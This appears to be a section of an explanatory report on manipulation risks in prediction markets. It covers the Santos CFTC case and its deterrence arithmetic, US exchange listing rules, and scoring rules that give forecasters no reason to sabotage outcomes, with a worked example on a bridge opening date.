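The argument is older than Kalshi. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding the Policy Analysis Market, which would have used bets to forecast developments in the Middle East, including coups, assassinations and the stability of governments. One example presented to Congress was a biological attack on Israel. The Pentagon cancelled the project within days of the first press reports that July.

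The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that people could bet on an attack and then help carry it out. They could also trade to mislead American officials who relied on the prices. Senator Tom Daschle said the market could give people an incentive to commit terrorism.

Macey and Enriques think these objections were right about only some of the contracts. They would ban a contract on a biological attack but see no problem with one on regime change in Iran. The second judgment seems too quick, because although few traders can bring down a government, some people plan operations that might. Prosecutors allege that an American soldier used classified plans for the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to make more than $400,000 on event contracts. He is accused only of using information, but someone senior enough to order or delay such an operation could also change the outcome.

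The attack contract would be dangerous even with small bets. The break-even condition suggests that such bets would rarely earn enough to pay for a terrorist attack, but even one success would do enormous harm, and a small stake might attract someone who already wanted to attack. Cancelling the whole market also meant giving up forecasts of events that almost no trader could influence, so nobody learned whether those forecasts would have been any good.

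### What the penalty for George Santos would deter

On July 31, 2026, the CFTC settled its first prediction-market manipulation case, against George Santos, according to Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Santos first bet that he would attend the State of the Union address, asked his followers which of two suits to wear, and made about $3,500. Bad weather then threatened his trip, and he spent more than $8,500 on contracts that paid if he stayed away.

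Santos agreed to repay his $17,570 profit and pay a $17,500 fine. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) adds that he accepted a three-year trading ban.

Suppose someone considers copying him and expects the same profit and punishment. With probability 1 − d they keep $17,570, and with probability d they repay it and lose another $17,500. They break even when

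(1 − d) × 17,570 = d × 17,500,

which gives a d of 50.1 percent. If they think the chance of getting caught is lower than that, the trade has a positive expected profit. Repaying the money only puts the trader back where they started, so the fine has to do the rest of the work.

The trading ban lowers the break-even chance for someone who expected to make money from other contracts. If a trader would have earned $5,000 a year, a three-year ban costs them $15,000 and the break-even chance falls to 35 percent. For someone who trades only on their own plans, the ban may cost very little.

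Kalshi separately banned Santos for life and fined him $71,356, according to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. With both fines included, the break-even chance is about 17 percent, so the exchange's penalty adds much more deterrence than the government's if the next trader expects to face both.

If a trader caught manipulating the outcome must repay the profit and pay a fine of m times that profit, manipulation breaks even when the chance of being caught is 1/(1 + m).

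| Fine as a multiple of the profit | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |

Santos's chance of getting caught was probably well above half, because he posted publicly about a contract on his own movements. A friend who traded for him would have been harder to find. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. That should raise d, but an investigator would still have to connect the friend to the person who controls the event.

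The case doesn't settle the argument over banning contracts. Macey and Enriques list the Santos contract among those that are easy to manipulate, but they say the harm fell on people betting for fun and on the exchange. In a footnote, they suggest letting exchanges decide whether to list such contracts when rigging the event can't cause public harm. Their view of this contract is fairly close to that of Turk, Holden and Haugh.

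### The rules for US exchanges

US exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". They must also monitor trading in real time, according to Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*. The listing rule could exclude every contract whose outcome one person controls, but Kalshi still listed the bets on Coinbase's earnings call and the contract on Santos's attendance.

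Exchanges also have a duty to discipline traders. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* reports that no exchange had publicly disciplined a trader over alleged manipulation of an event contract until February 25, 2026, when Kalshi announced two cases.

A separate provision lets the CFTC prohibit contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. On June 12, 2026, the agency proposed factors for making that decision, including how useful the price would be as information, whether the contract threatened market integrity, and whether the exchange could administer it properly. Macey and Enriques read the proposal as separating narrow outcomes that an individual can influence from broad ones with objective settlement criteria.

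The CFTC took comments until July 27 and approved a final rule on December 4, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication.

The new rule probably won't determine what happens to most mention markets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains that the proposal concerned contracts that already met the other requirements, including the one on manipulation. Unless the CFTC treats a bet on an executive's words as gaming, the older manipulation requirement is still the main obstacle to listing it.

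### A score that never rewards sabotage

A company that runs its own forecasts has more freedom than an exchange because it can write the payment formula. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for "principal-aligned" formulas, which give a forecaster no reason to harm the principal.

Suppose the company wants a product to launch on time. Let x be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the probability that the forecaster reports. The company pays

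S[x − (x − r)²].

This is the Brier deduction plus a bonus of S when the wanted event occurs. If the launch is on time, the payment is S(2r − r²). If it is late, the forecaster pays Sr². With a true probability of q, the expected payment is therefore

q × S(2r − r²) − (1 − q) × Sr² = S(2qr − r²) = S[q² − (r − q)²].

The forecaster maximizes its expected payment by reporting r = q, which gives an expected payment of S·q². Lowering q reduces that amount, so the forecaster never gains from sabotage.

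| Chance of an on-time launch | Expected payment, S minus the Brier deduction | Expected payment, aligned score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $0 |
| 10% | $91 | $1 |
| 50% | $75 | $25 |
| 70% | $79 | $49 |
| 100% | $100 | $100 |

With S at $100, a forecaster who sees a 70 percent chance of an on-time launch could gain $21 under the ordinary Brier score by delaying the launch. Under the aligned score, the same sabotage would cost the forecaster $49.

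The protection also holds after the forecaster has submitted a report. Under the ordinary score, the analyst who reported a 10 percent chance of meeting the sales target in effect held 80 contracts that pay if the target is missed. The bonus adds 100 contracts that pay if it is met, leaving the analyst with a net 20 of those. A smaller bonus would leave some pessimistic forecasters with a reason to sabotage the event.

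One practical drawback is that a forecaster can owe money. Someone who reports 70 percent pays $49 if the launch is late. The company can prevent this by adding a fixed fee of S, which doesn't change the incentives but makes the forecast cost more.

Bacon and colleagues applied the same idea to their manager and worker, who could collude on a slow schedule. Their solution pays both people by a formula that rewards an accurate forecast but always pays less the longer the task takes. For example, for tasks of less than 15 days, each could receive 400 − 30t + 2tr − r² dollars, where t is the number of days taken and r is the forecast. If the task takes 8 or 12 days at full effort, with equal probability, each earns an average of $200 by honestly forecasting 10 days and working at full effort, but $184 by forecasting 12 days and always finishing on the twelfth.

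#### Why protection costs more with more people

Shi and colleagues also proved that with n agents, the cost of a principal-aligned mechanism relative to one that ignores sabotage grows in proportion to n in the worst case. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) restates this as paying up to n times as much.

Hanson's shared market shows where the extra cost comes from. The aligned score pays exactly what a trader would earn by moving a shared Brier market from zero to r. Since the price starts at zero, that trader can only buy, and so gains only if the wanted event becomes more likely. But if the trader moves the price to 70 percent, a colleague who trades next can move it back to zero, sabotage the launch and collect $49.

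To prevent this, the company can score each person separately, starting from zero. If ten people all correctly report 70 percent, the company pays an average total of $490. In the shared market it would pay an average of $49, all to the first person.

The company could avoid the expense by paying everyone a flat fee, but then nobody would have a financial reason to be honest. Shi and colleagues therefore compare mechanisms that give each agent some minimum incentive to be honest. In their erratum, they define a rule as providing an incentive of c if, for any answer a lazy forecaster might always give, there is some true probability at which honesty would pay at least c more. With S at $100, the safest fixed answer is 50 percent. It pays at most $25 less than honesty, which happens when the event is certain or impossible, so the rule provides an incentive of $25.

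A company can spend less by giving separate aligned scores only to people who can affect the launch. Everyone else can share an ordinary market at no extra risk, as long as the people who can affect the launch don't trade through them.

#### When the formula is aligned but the forecaster isn't

The aligned score removes the incentive to sabotage the event but increases the incentive to help it along. Raising the chance of an on-time launch from 70 to 100 percent earns the forecaster $51. The company may welcome this, unless the forecaster does it by skipping a safety test. The formula pays for the event as the company defined it, which may not be exactly what the company wants.

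This safeguard also doesn't help a principal who wants nobody to influence the outcome. The principal in a public election market may have no preferred winner, but any strictly proper scoring rule would still reward some changes in the probability of a candidate winning.

Outside stakes are another problem. The forecaster who would lose $49 by sabotaging the launch will still do it if a rival firm offers $1,000. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, notes that Shi and colleagues leave out such interests, and studies how to correct for them when an expert benefits from the principal's decision. If a division head would gain $30 when a project is approved, the company can subtract $30 from the forecasting payment whenever it approves the project, so the division head has no reason to exaggerate demand. The company needs to know how much the division head would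 gain, but Boutilier shows that a small error in this figure leaves only a limited incentive to misreport.

### Choosing safeguards for one contract

A principal can work through the choice in five steps.

1. Decide what the forecast is worth and how much harm a changed outcome would do.
2. List the people who could change the event or its record, and compare what each could gain with what it would cost them.
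3. Raise the cost of intervening or the chance of detection where that is cheap.
4. If someone could still profit, limit that person's stake first and everyone else's only as far as necessary.
5. Compare the value of the forecast with the harm that could still occur, and drop the contract if the harm is larger.

Suppose a city wants to know whether a new bridge will open by September 1 so it can plan its bus routes. A good forecast is worth $3,000 to the city, and a late opening would cost it $50,000. The city considers a contract that pays $1 if the bridge opens late. The contract would trade at an accurate price of 40 cents, and buying 400 contracts would raise the price by 1 cent.

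Three people could try to win by intervening. Each would lose $20,000 in future pay if caught. The table shows the most each could make by buying until the price reached the new probability.

| Person and action | Chance of a late opening | Most they could earn on contracts | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector orders a needless retest | 40% to 90% | $5,000 | $500 + 10% × $20,000 = $2,500 |
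| Worker slows down | 40% to 45% | $50 | $100 + 5% × $20,000 = $1,100 |
| Clerk records a false opening date | 40% to 100% | $7,200 | 90% × $20,000 = $18,000 |

Only the inspector has a profitable plan. The clerk could earn the most but would almost certainly get caught, because everyone can see whether cars are crossing the bridge.

The city can start by having another engineer review every retest. If that doubles the chance of detection to 20 percent, the inspector's expected cost rises to $4,500. This is still less than $5,000, so the city also has to limit the stake.

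Barring the inspector from trading would not stop a friend from trading instead. A cap of 2,000 contracts per person would limit the friend's gain to $950. The inspector would need seven friends trading at the cap to cover the $4,500, and any of them might reveal the scheme.

The city shouldn't set the cap much lower. Suppose an honest forecaster spends $120 on research and learns that the chance of a late opening is 50 percent. With a cap of 2,000 contracts, the forecaster earns $150, for a profit of $30. With a cap of 1,000, the forecaster earns $87.50 and would have done better to skip the research.

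The contractor building the bridge deserves an exception. It will owe the city $100,000 if the bridge opens late, so it would still lose $90,000 from a delay even if it held 10,000 contracts that pay out for one. The contracts would partly insure it against a delay without giving it a reason to work slowly.

The city might also want the inspector's own forecast, and could consider an aligned score with S at $1,000. At a 60 percent chance of opening on time, the inspector would expect $360, and would lose nearly all of it by ordering the needless retest. But passing an unsafe bridge would raise the expected payment to $1,000. The city should ask for this forecast as part of the inspector's job and not tie any pay to the opening date.

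If the city thinks these measures leave a 2 percent chance that somebody's bet will cause a late opening, the expected harm is $1,000. The forecast is worth $3,000, so it is still worth having. Above 6 percent, the city would do better to drop the contract and pay a consultant a flat fee for a forecast.
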